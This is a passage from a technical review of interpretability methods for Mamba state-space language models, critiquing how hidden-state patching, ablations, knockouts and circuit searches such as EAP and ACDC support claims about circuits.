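Mamba's only memory of earlier text is each layer's hidden state and the few recent inputs that its convolution still needs. Replacing both in all 48 layers after the word "museum" with their values from the corrupted run makes the rest of the run exactly what the model would compute on the corrupted first sentence followed by the clean second sentence. If those two sentences make an ordinary prompt, the corrupted memory and the clean text are an ordinary combination for the model.

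Replacing only layer 39's state leaves "Ivan" stored in that layer and "Felix" in the other 47. Each layer's state is realistic on its own, but no prompt produces this combination, because all the layers process the same text.

#### How sensitive recurrent models are to strange states

Recurrent models often perform worse on texts longer than those they trained on. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes the unexplored states hypothesis, that this happens because long texts produce hidden states of a kind that did not occur in training. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, for example, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, where training texts ended.

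They tested the hypothesis by briefly training models from unusual starting states. One method, state passing, starts each text with the final state from a different text. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000. The improved models had even larger state values at almost every position, so the size of those values wasn't what had caused the failure on long texts.

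This is mostly reassuring for circuit studies. An IOI prompt has about 20 tokens, and resample ablation takes the replacement from the same position in a nearly identical prompt, so the state resembles many from training. But Buitrago Ruiz and Gu carried over or altered the model's state as a whole, so their results don't show how a model behaves when one layer's state conflicts with the rest.

#### When the contradiction matters

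*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of patching push activations outside their natural range. The paper calls this harmless if the change lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, and pernicious if it triggers behaviour that the network doesn't normally use. In one illustration, two coordinates of an activation normally vary together, so replacing only one of them with its value from another natural activation can push the result outside the natural range. Layer 39's memory and the other layers' memories also vary together on real text.

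In Mamba's harmful case, a late layer might receive "Ivan" from layer 39 and "Felix" from elsewhere, and make both names less likely because they conflict. The patch would then damage the answer partly by triggering a reaction to the conflict that never occurs on normal text. Such cases are hard to rule out because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

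In Mamba, a researcher could corrupt the state in layer 39 alone, then in more and more layers, until every layer has the same corrupted history. If corrupting layer 39 alone produces most of the effect of corrupting every layer, the conflict between corrupted and clean histories can't be contributing much. The last run is also a natural reference point, because it is equivalent to running the model on a real text.

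### Zeroing, averaging and resampling

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso prefer resample ablation because zeros and averages can be values that the model never produces. In a Mamba layer there is a further problem with zeros, which is that they do something different in each place:

- A layer output of zero removes the layer's contribution at that token and leaves its memory intact.
- A hidden state of zero makes the layer forget everything so far. This is a normal state at the start of a text, but not in the middle of one.
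- An SSM input of zero makes $B$, $C$ and $x$ all zero, so the layer writes nothing and its SSM outputs nothing at that token. The step size is still $\mathrm{softplus}(b_\Delta)$, so the memory continues to fade.
- A step size of zero gives $\bar{A}=1$ and $\bar{B}=0$. The layer keeps its whole memory and writes nothing, as if the token weren't there.

The effect of ablating the step size depends on the code. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* uses the same name for two different interventions. The Mamba-1 version sets the final step size to zero, while the Mamba-2 version removes only the input-dependent part and leaves a learned constant that still determines a step size, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

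Giving a nonlinear layer an average input doesn't make it produce its average output, even when the input looks moderate. If one token has a step size of 0.1 and another has 1, the layer keeps 64% of its memory on average, but it keeps only 58% when both tokens use the average step size of 0.55. SiLU, the gate and the product of $\Delta$, $B$ and $x$ all add similar differences.

Resampling avoids these problems because the step size comes from a real token in a real prompt. However, the result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Resampling also inserts a wrong name as well as removing the right one, so a low score can reflect the inserted name pushing the model toward a wrong answer. Zeroing a layer's output doesn't favor a particular wrong answer, so it was useful that both methods agreed on layers 0 and 39.

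#### Deleting a direction

Some studies intervene more narrowly, removing only the direction in which a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) finds the information. Jiang tested this on small models and pretrained ones, and found that it removes far less information than researchers assume. In a four-layer Mamba that tracks whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, a probe on the last layer was 98.7% accurate. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe was 98.8% accurate.

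Deleting the direction a probe reads may not remove the information, because an activation can store it redundantly. If the activation holds the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$. A new probe can read the second copy, and the model might too. When Jiang removed one direction after another until no linear probe could find the information, the two pretrained models' accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

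The name-swapping edit in layer 39 subtracts one average vector and adds another. It shows that those vectors can control the answer, but not that they contain all the layer's information about a name. Replacing the entire SSM input with its corrupted value leaves no second copy of that information at that point in the layer, so it better tests whether the model depends on the information there.

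### What a resample ablation leaves in place

The hidden state is a sum, and a resample ablation leaves in place every term that is the same in both prompts, unless a changed step size shrinks it. "Museum", for example, contributes the same vector before and after the patch. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso accept this limit in their search for layers that must move information between tokens, because they only care about movement that the answer depends on. But an answer can also depend on information the prompts share. Resampling a layer that stores "two people are giving something to a third" would have no effect under any of the five corruptions, though mean ablation could detect the layer.

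The two prompts also have to line up token by token, quite strictly in a recurrent model. If the corrupted name had two tokens instead of one, the model's state at any later word would have gone through one extra update, and the convolution would cover different neighbouring tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso avoided the extra update by using single-token names. They also suggest labelling tokens by role, which would match up the words but wouldn't remove the extra update.

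Finally, other parts of the model may compensate for a patch. Redundant layers can do this in any architecture, but in Mamba a later token can also repair the patched state, as the second mention of "Ruth" does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso allow for such backup behaviour when they interpret layer 39's weak edges before the last token. Patching a layer's state after every token, instead of once, would prevent repair within that layer, but another layer could still supply the name.

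### Blocking the path between two tokens

Researchers who study transformers can ask more precisely whether the token at position $q$ uses information from the token at position $k$. Attention knockout tests this by setting the attention score from $q$ to $k$ to minus infinity before the softmax, so that $q$ gives $k$ no weight. It leaves every other connection from $k$ intact.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to do the same in Mamba. The SSM looks suitable because a single explicit term describes what position $q$ receives from position $k$ through the hidden state. Ali and colleagues had earlier interpreted this term as a hidden form of attention. Sharma and colleagues subtracted it from the SSM's output at $q$, but the model could often still refer to the token at $k$, both when copying and when recalling facts.

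Subtracting one term leaves other routes open because the short convolution runs before the SSM and spans four tokens in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The SSM's inputs at $k+1$, $k+2$ and $k+3$ therefore also contain information from token $k$. The problem is worse if this model stores a name one token late, as the smaller models do, because the subtraction then removes only a minor route and leaves the main one.

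Subtracting the other three terms as well doesn't work, because SiLU is nonlinear and acts on the sum that the convolution produces. Suppose token $k$ and the current token each contribute 1 to a channel. SiLU turns their sum of 2 into 1.76, but it would turn 1 alone into 0.73. Token $k$'s share is 0.73 if it is counted first and 1.03 if it is counted second, so there is no single amount to subtract.

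A researcher may be able to avoid this by running the layer's convolution and SSM a second time with token $k$'s input replaced, and using the second result only at position $q$. This requires no subtraction, and other positions keep their clean values. The result would still include any erasure that the replacement causes, so the method would measure everything that $k$ does to $q$ within the layer, not only what $q$ retrieves from $k$.

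#### Cutting a token off from everything after it

Sharma and colleagues instead replaced the convolution's input at token $k$ with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which cuts $k$ off from all later tokens at once. They did this in windows of ten layers, on 700 facts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which show what the question is about, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. The effect of blocking the subject peaked in the early layers, where the researchers think the model joins the subject's tokens together, and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64, where the model seems to pass on information about the subject.

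They don't claim that the information goes straight to the last token, because blocking $k$ also changes the tokens between $k$ and the end, and any of those could have passed it on. The replacement also affects how the layer processes token $k$ itself, and it uses an average input, which the model would not normally see.

#### Mamba Knockout

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to cutting single connections. They set the hidden-attention entry for a pair of tokens to zero in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, usually in nine consecutive layers at a time, and compared the results with GPT-2's. They used 672 facts that all the models got right.

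In every model, blocking the path from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. This agrees with the second peak that Sharma and colleagues found, and it also shows where the information goes, which their method couldn't establish. Endy and colleagues got nearly the same result when they blocked the path in only the third of channels with the slowest-fading memory. Blocking it in only the third with the fastest-fading memory made little difference. Both results are what one would expect if the information travels through the hidden state.

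Endy and colleagues conclude that the direct approach works, but the two papers set different standards. Sharma and colleagues wanted the cut to stop the model from using the token, and it didn't. Endy and colleagues show that the cut does measurable damage where it would be expected. Both findings can be true if the cut is partial, and zeroing the entry leaves the convolution intact. In "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution can carry information from "Music" into the SSM's input at "is". Blocking the subject leaves that route open, but blocking the words after the subject closes it, so some of the damage attributed to those words may come from losing information about the subject. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain what the convolution or the gate does.

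One result from Endy and colleagues should make readers cautious about the knockout method. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, regardless of its starting value. They call this surprising and leave it to future work. These layers might normally suppress the answer. But the model already got every fact in the set right, so anything that made it more confident in its first choice would produce the same result. Running the test on facts the model gets wrong would distinguish these explanations. Endy and colleagues concede that the knockout puts the model in an unnatural condition, and this result may mostly reflect that.

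The experiment is also limited by the size of its windows, since a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the network in the smallest models. Circuit studies need to identify which layer moved the information, and neither version of the experiment was precise enough to do so.

### Matching the patch to the claim

A patch supports a claim only if its result would have been different had the claim been false. The table lists the most suitable patch for each claim about Mamba in circuit studies, and the alternative explanation that the patch can't rule out.

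| Claim | Patch | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| The layer uses what arrives at this token | layer input | it may process the token in place and never move it |
| The layer fetches information from the previous token | convolution slice | the change may act through the step size |
| Information enters the memory at this token | SSM input | the patch may have erased what was already there |
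| The layer holds something it needs later | hidden state | any earlier token could have supplied it |
| The layer passes information on at this token | layer output | other tokens may carry redundant copies |
| One token draws directly on another | hidden-attention entry | the convolution may provide a second route |

For layer 39 in mamba-370m, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the first, second, fourth and fifth of these. Together they support a fairly specific account of how the layer fetches, holds and passes on the names. The name-swapping edit partly covers the third. The missing experiment would corrupt only the step size's effect on the decay, just after the fourth and fifth names. If the model still answers correctly, the damage from corrupting those names comes from the information they add to the layer's state, not from the earlier information they cause it to lose.

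## Whether a circuit found by ablation is the only one

A well-chosen patch can show that a component matters for a task, but not that a search has found every component that matters or that a different search wouldn't have found another set with the same effect. Yuhang Jiang and Bowen Zhang tested this in Mamba in their June 2026 paper, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, which studies the components that respond to boundary tokens, mainly line breaks and the marker at the start of a text.

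### How the audit worked

The step size tends to rise at boundary tokens, so the model overwrites more of its memory there. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers, where heads tend to put much of their attention on the first token.

In Mamba-1, each channel has its own step size. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a step size. A layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 has 5,120 step sizes, while a layer of the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, which is equally wide, has 80. The audit therefore selects and ablates single channels in Mamba-1 and whole heads in Mamba-2.

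To select these units, Jiang and Zhang recorded the value that each unit passes through a softplus to get Δ. They averaged it within each of four classes of token, including start markers and newlines, in 30 documents from wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A unit counts as responding to a class if its average there is more than 0.5 above its average on other tokens. Units that respond only to the start marker are start specialists, and units that respond to exactly two classes are dual. The 2.7B Mamba-2 has 5,120 heads, of which 254 are start specialists and 1,810 are dual. Jiang and Zhang call this rule a probe, although it involves no trained classifier.

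They then ablated the selected units in several ways, some of which changed Δ while others silenced the units' output. They measured how much the model's loss, in nats, rose on the first eight tokens after the start marker and at positions where the next token is a newline. A rise of 1 nat means the model gives the right token, on average, about 37% of the probability it gave before.

Silencing any few hundred heads does some damage, so most comparisons subtract the average damage caused by silencing 30 random sets of the same size. Jiang and Zhang also repeated the main tests on Pile-10k, a more varied set of texts. They kept the units selected on wikitext-2, so this shows whether those units matter on other text, but not whether the same rule would select them again on Pile-10k.

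The start specialists mattered in all four models in the main experiment. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, silencing them raised the loss after the start marker by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels did. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, silencing them raised it by 1.84 nats more than silencing random heads did.

### Two sets of heads with little in common

Jiang and Zhang made a second selection in Mamba-2 by taking the same number of heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7B model, the two selections of 254 heads share 13, about as many as two random selections of that size would share ($254^2/5{,}120 \approx 12.6$). The overlap is probably so small because the specialist rule excludes any head that also responds to a second class, however strongly it responds to the start marker.

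The table shows the rise in loss minus the rise from random sets of the same size. "Start" means the tokens after the start marker.

| Heads silenced | 1.3B, start | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, start | 2.7B, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| shared heads (11 or 13) | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
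| most active without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Ablating either selection does similar damage in the 2.7B model, and the shared heads don't account for all of it. In every column, at least one selection still does more damage than random heads when the shared heads are left working. Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither selection is the only location of the effect.

That conclusion is fair, but the numbers give little support to the stronger idea of two interchangeable circuits. The last column is the only one where both selections still matter without the shared heads. In the 1.3B model, ablating the specialists' unshared heads does less damage than ablating random ones, so the 11 shared heads can account for the specialists' whole effect. The same is true of the most active heads on the 2.7B start tokens. A simpler explanation for these three columns is that one selection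 missed heads that the other included.

Even the last column doesn't show two circuits. If each selection were enough for the task on its own, silencing one would hardly change the loss, because the model could still use the other. Silencing either one does large damage, which suggests that the model needs heads from both, as it would if each selection contained part of one larger circuit. Testing whether a selection is enough would require keeping it and silencing all the other heads, which Jiang and Zhang don't report doing.

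The newline result also depends heavily on the text. Silencing the specialists in the 2.7B model raises the newline loss by 7.3 nats on wikitext-2 but by only 1.6 nats on Pile-10k, and the comparison of the two selections used only wikitext-2. Jiang and Zhang registered their main experiment in advance but added this comparison while revising the paper.

They did register a prediction that at least three of four other measures of the state sink would pick out much the same units as their own rule, with a Jaccard overlap (shared units divided by all units in either set) above 0.4. The prediction failed. The overlap was at most about 0.15, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. So researchers using different measures can disagree about which units belong to the state sink before they ablate anything.

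### Similar responses, different effects

Dual heads respond similarly to start markers and newlines. The cosine similarity between their average responses to the two is about 0.9, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the start specialists. One might therefore expect the dual heads to matter more for predicting newlines.

On wikitext-2, the opposite happened. Silencing the specialists in the 2.7B model raised the newline loss by 7.42 nats more than silencing random heads did, while silencing the dual heads left the loss 5.79 nats lower than silencing random heads did. The model predicted newlines slightly better without its 1,810 dual heads, which make up over a third of the total. On Pile-10k the specialists still mattered more, but silencing them raised the loss by only 1.57 nats more than silencing random heads, compared with 0.53 for the dual heads. The contrast was weaker in the 1.3B model.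 There, silencing the dual heads left the loss 1.08 nats lower than silencing random heads did, but this difference disappeared once Jiang and Zhang excluded specialists from the random sets.

The cosine similarity was already weak evidence. Random heads matched for number and depth reach 0.82 to 0.86, and heads that respond to three or more classes reach about 0.9, as the dual heads do. Most heads that respond to boundaries seem to do so in similar ways, so their responses are a poor guide to what the model uses them for.

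### Changing Δ and silencing the output

Jiang and Zhang selected the specialists by their Δ, so they also tested whether changing Δ does the same damage as silencing the heads. The table gives the rise in loss after the start marker on wikitext-2, without subtracting the result for a random set.

| Model | Δ ablated to zero | Δ set to its median | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
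| Mamba-1 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

Changing Δ in Mamba-2 never moved the loss by more than 0.16 nats, including in the newline results, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Δ therefore accounts for little of these heads' effect on the loss, although it is the signal that identifies them.

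The difference between the two architectures is less clear than the first column suggests, because only the Mamba-2 version of this ablation leaves a learned constant in the step size. Setting Δ to its median, which also leaves the layer with a working step size, does little damage after the start marker in Mamba-1 either. (The Mamba-1 newline results follow no clear pattern, and random channels sometimes did more damage than the specialists.)

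The Mamba-2 result shows that the specialists' contribution hardly depends on how Δ varies from token to token, but the step size could still matter. Silencing a head removes everything it does at every token, so it will usually do more damage than changing one quantity inside the head. Jiang and Zhang silenced the heads in two ways, with identical results, and they acknowledge that this can't separate the gate's contribution from that of the rest of the head.

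Silencing a component can also exaggerate how much task-specific information it carries. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an example from a small pilot study of transformers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a roughly constant signal that the model relied on, not information about a particular city. Some of the damage in Mamba-2 could have the same cause, and resampling the heads' outputs from other texts would show how much.

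### A retrieval test that complicates the Mamba-1 result

Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the start specialists matter for finding one fact in a long text. They used texts of 1,024 tokens, with the fact at one of three depths, and ran 30 trials per condition. A trial succeeded if the average loss on the answer's tokens was below 3 nats.

The intact Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B both succeeded in all 30 trials. Silencing the start specialists made both fail in all 30. Silencing a random set of the same size caused no failures, though only one random set was tested.

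The random set may have been too easy a control because its units could have had much lower Δ values. Jiang and Zhang therefore also silenced the non-specialists with the largest Δ inputs, matching the number of specialists in each layer. Mamba-2 still succeeded every time, which suggests that its specialists have a particular role in retrieval. Mamba-1 failed every time, so silencing channels that included no start specialists destroyed retrieval as completely as silencing the start specialists had.

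This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the problem appears in Mamba-2 heads but not in Mamba-1 channels. Jiang and Zhang say that several different subsets of channels matter in Mamba-1, which is a form of the problem they describe for Mamba-2. They also compared the two selections only in Mamba-2, not in Mamba-1.

They suggest that Mamba-2 is more vulnerable because a whole head shares one Δ, which leaves fewer heads free to specialize in one kind of token. To check whether larger units alone could explain the difference, they put Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64. About 29% of the groups were still start specialists, compared with 5% of Mamba-2's heads, so unit size alone doesn't explain the difference. The shared Δ remains a possible cause, but the models also differ in head size, state size and training data.

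They also note that most of their main confidence intervals account for the choice of random set but not the choice of documents or the selection of the specialists. They didn't study hybrid models, and they say that heads that respond to punctuation or other untested classes may form further sets that matter.

### Distributed computation in Mamba-130M

Mohan and colleagues (February 2026) also concluded that Mamba's computation doesn't reside in one self-contained circuit. However, they use "circuit" to mean a group of activation dimensions that carry a signal about the task, which they found with a sparse autoencoder or a linear probe. Such a group has no edges and may not be enough to perform the task.

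They tested each group by copying its activations from one input into another, and by setting them to zero. The groups from the autoencoder scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, and those from the probe scored 0.55 and 0.42. They take the low sufficiency scores as a sign that several groups work together. That may be right, but a group would also score low if the method had missed some of the dimensions it needed.

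Their work on layer 20 shows how hard it is to tell which dimensions are important. They selected the 668 of the layer's 768 dimensions whose activations varied a lot. Zeroing these one at a time lowered accuracy by at least 2% in 435 cases. Yet ablating the group raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. The effects of single ablations are therefore weak evidence of what happens when many dimensions are ablated at once.

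Mohan and colleagues also ablated the learned constant in layer 20's step size, which changed 45% of the model's predictions. Jiang and Zhang left this constant in place in Mamba-2, so the step size may matter more there than 0.16 nats suggests. The evidence is weak, though, because Mohan and colleagues also found that removing all of layer 20 improved accuracy.

### What carries over to EAP and ACDC

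Ensign and Garriga-Alonso selected edges in mamba-370m by their estimated or measured effect on the answer, not by reading Δ, so the gap between a head's Δ and its effect does not count against their circuits. A different search might still have found different edges, and the audit is only indirect evidence about whether it would have.

ACDC experiments on transformers provide more direct evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits in five Pythia models for one copying task, in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen. The prompts used words from different frequency bands, with three runs per condition. The runs kept different edges, even within one band, but circuits from one band generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Small differences in the data can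 change which of several redundant connections ACDC keeps.

EAP and ACDC may also find different circuits. In the same study, circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients in the larger Pythia models recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. EAP scores each edge separately, so it can keep an edge while discarding the ones that feed it. Mamba's positional circuit contains such edges, including the one from layer 28 to layer 39 at the first name. The accuracy target in the Mamba study guards against choosing a circuit that performs poorly, but it makes the circuit larger.

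Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's results can't show whether the two methods would find the same circuit in Mamba, because ACDC searched only the edges that EAP had kept. The methods would probably find mostly the same layers, since the positional circuit includes nearly all of them, but they might find different edges and token positions.

### Running two searches on one task

Jiang and Zhang propose a simple check, which is to select components in a second way and then ablate the components unique to each selection. For IOI in mamba-370m, researchers could run EAP and ACDC separately on the full layer-level graph, which is small enough for ACDC to search without EAP narrowing it first.

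The check also requires ablating both sets of unshared edges together, because redundant routes can hide each other's effects. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes.

| Ablate EAP-only edges | Ablate ACDC-only edges | Ablate both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| little effect | little effect | little effect | the edges found by one search alone are mostly noise |
| little effect | little effect | large effect | the searches found alternative routes |
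| large effect | little effect | large effect | ACDC missed part of the circuit |
| little effect | large effect | large effect | EAP missed part of the circuit |
| large effect | large effect | large effect | each search found part of a larger circuit |

Researchers should also run each circuit with everything outside it ablated, because a circuit must, by definition, be sufficient for the task. These runs must keep only the edges the search selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

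Both searches should produce circuits of the same size, and each should run several times on fresh prompts. Otherwise, a difference between EAP and ACDC might be no larger than the difference between two runs of ACDC.

The model's confidence matters too. In a second experiment, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on questions that require two steps of reasoning. Across three models, patching all 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model preferred the right answer by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative. The pattern is still a good reason to measure the logit difference in the Mamba test as well as count wrong answers, since almost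 any damage can change an answer that was close to begin with.

Random edges are also too weak to be the only control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they treated whole attention heads and MLPs as the components, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. A Mamba test should include a circuit for another task in the same model, such as induction. If ablating the induction circuit's edges damages IOI performance as much as ablating the IOI circuit's edges, the edges found for IOI may be ones that many tasks in mamba-370m depend on.
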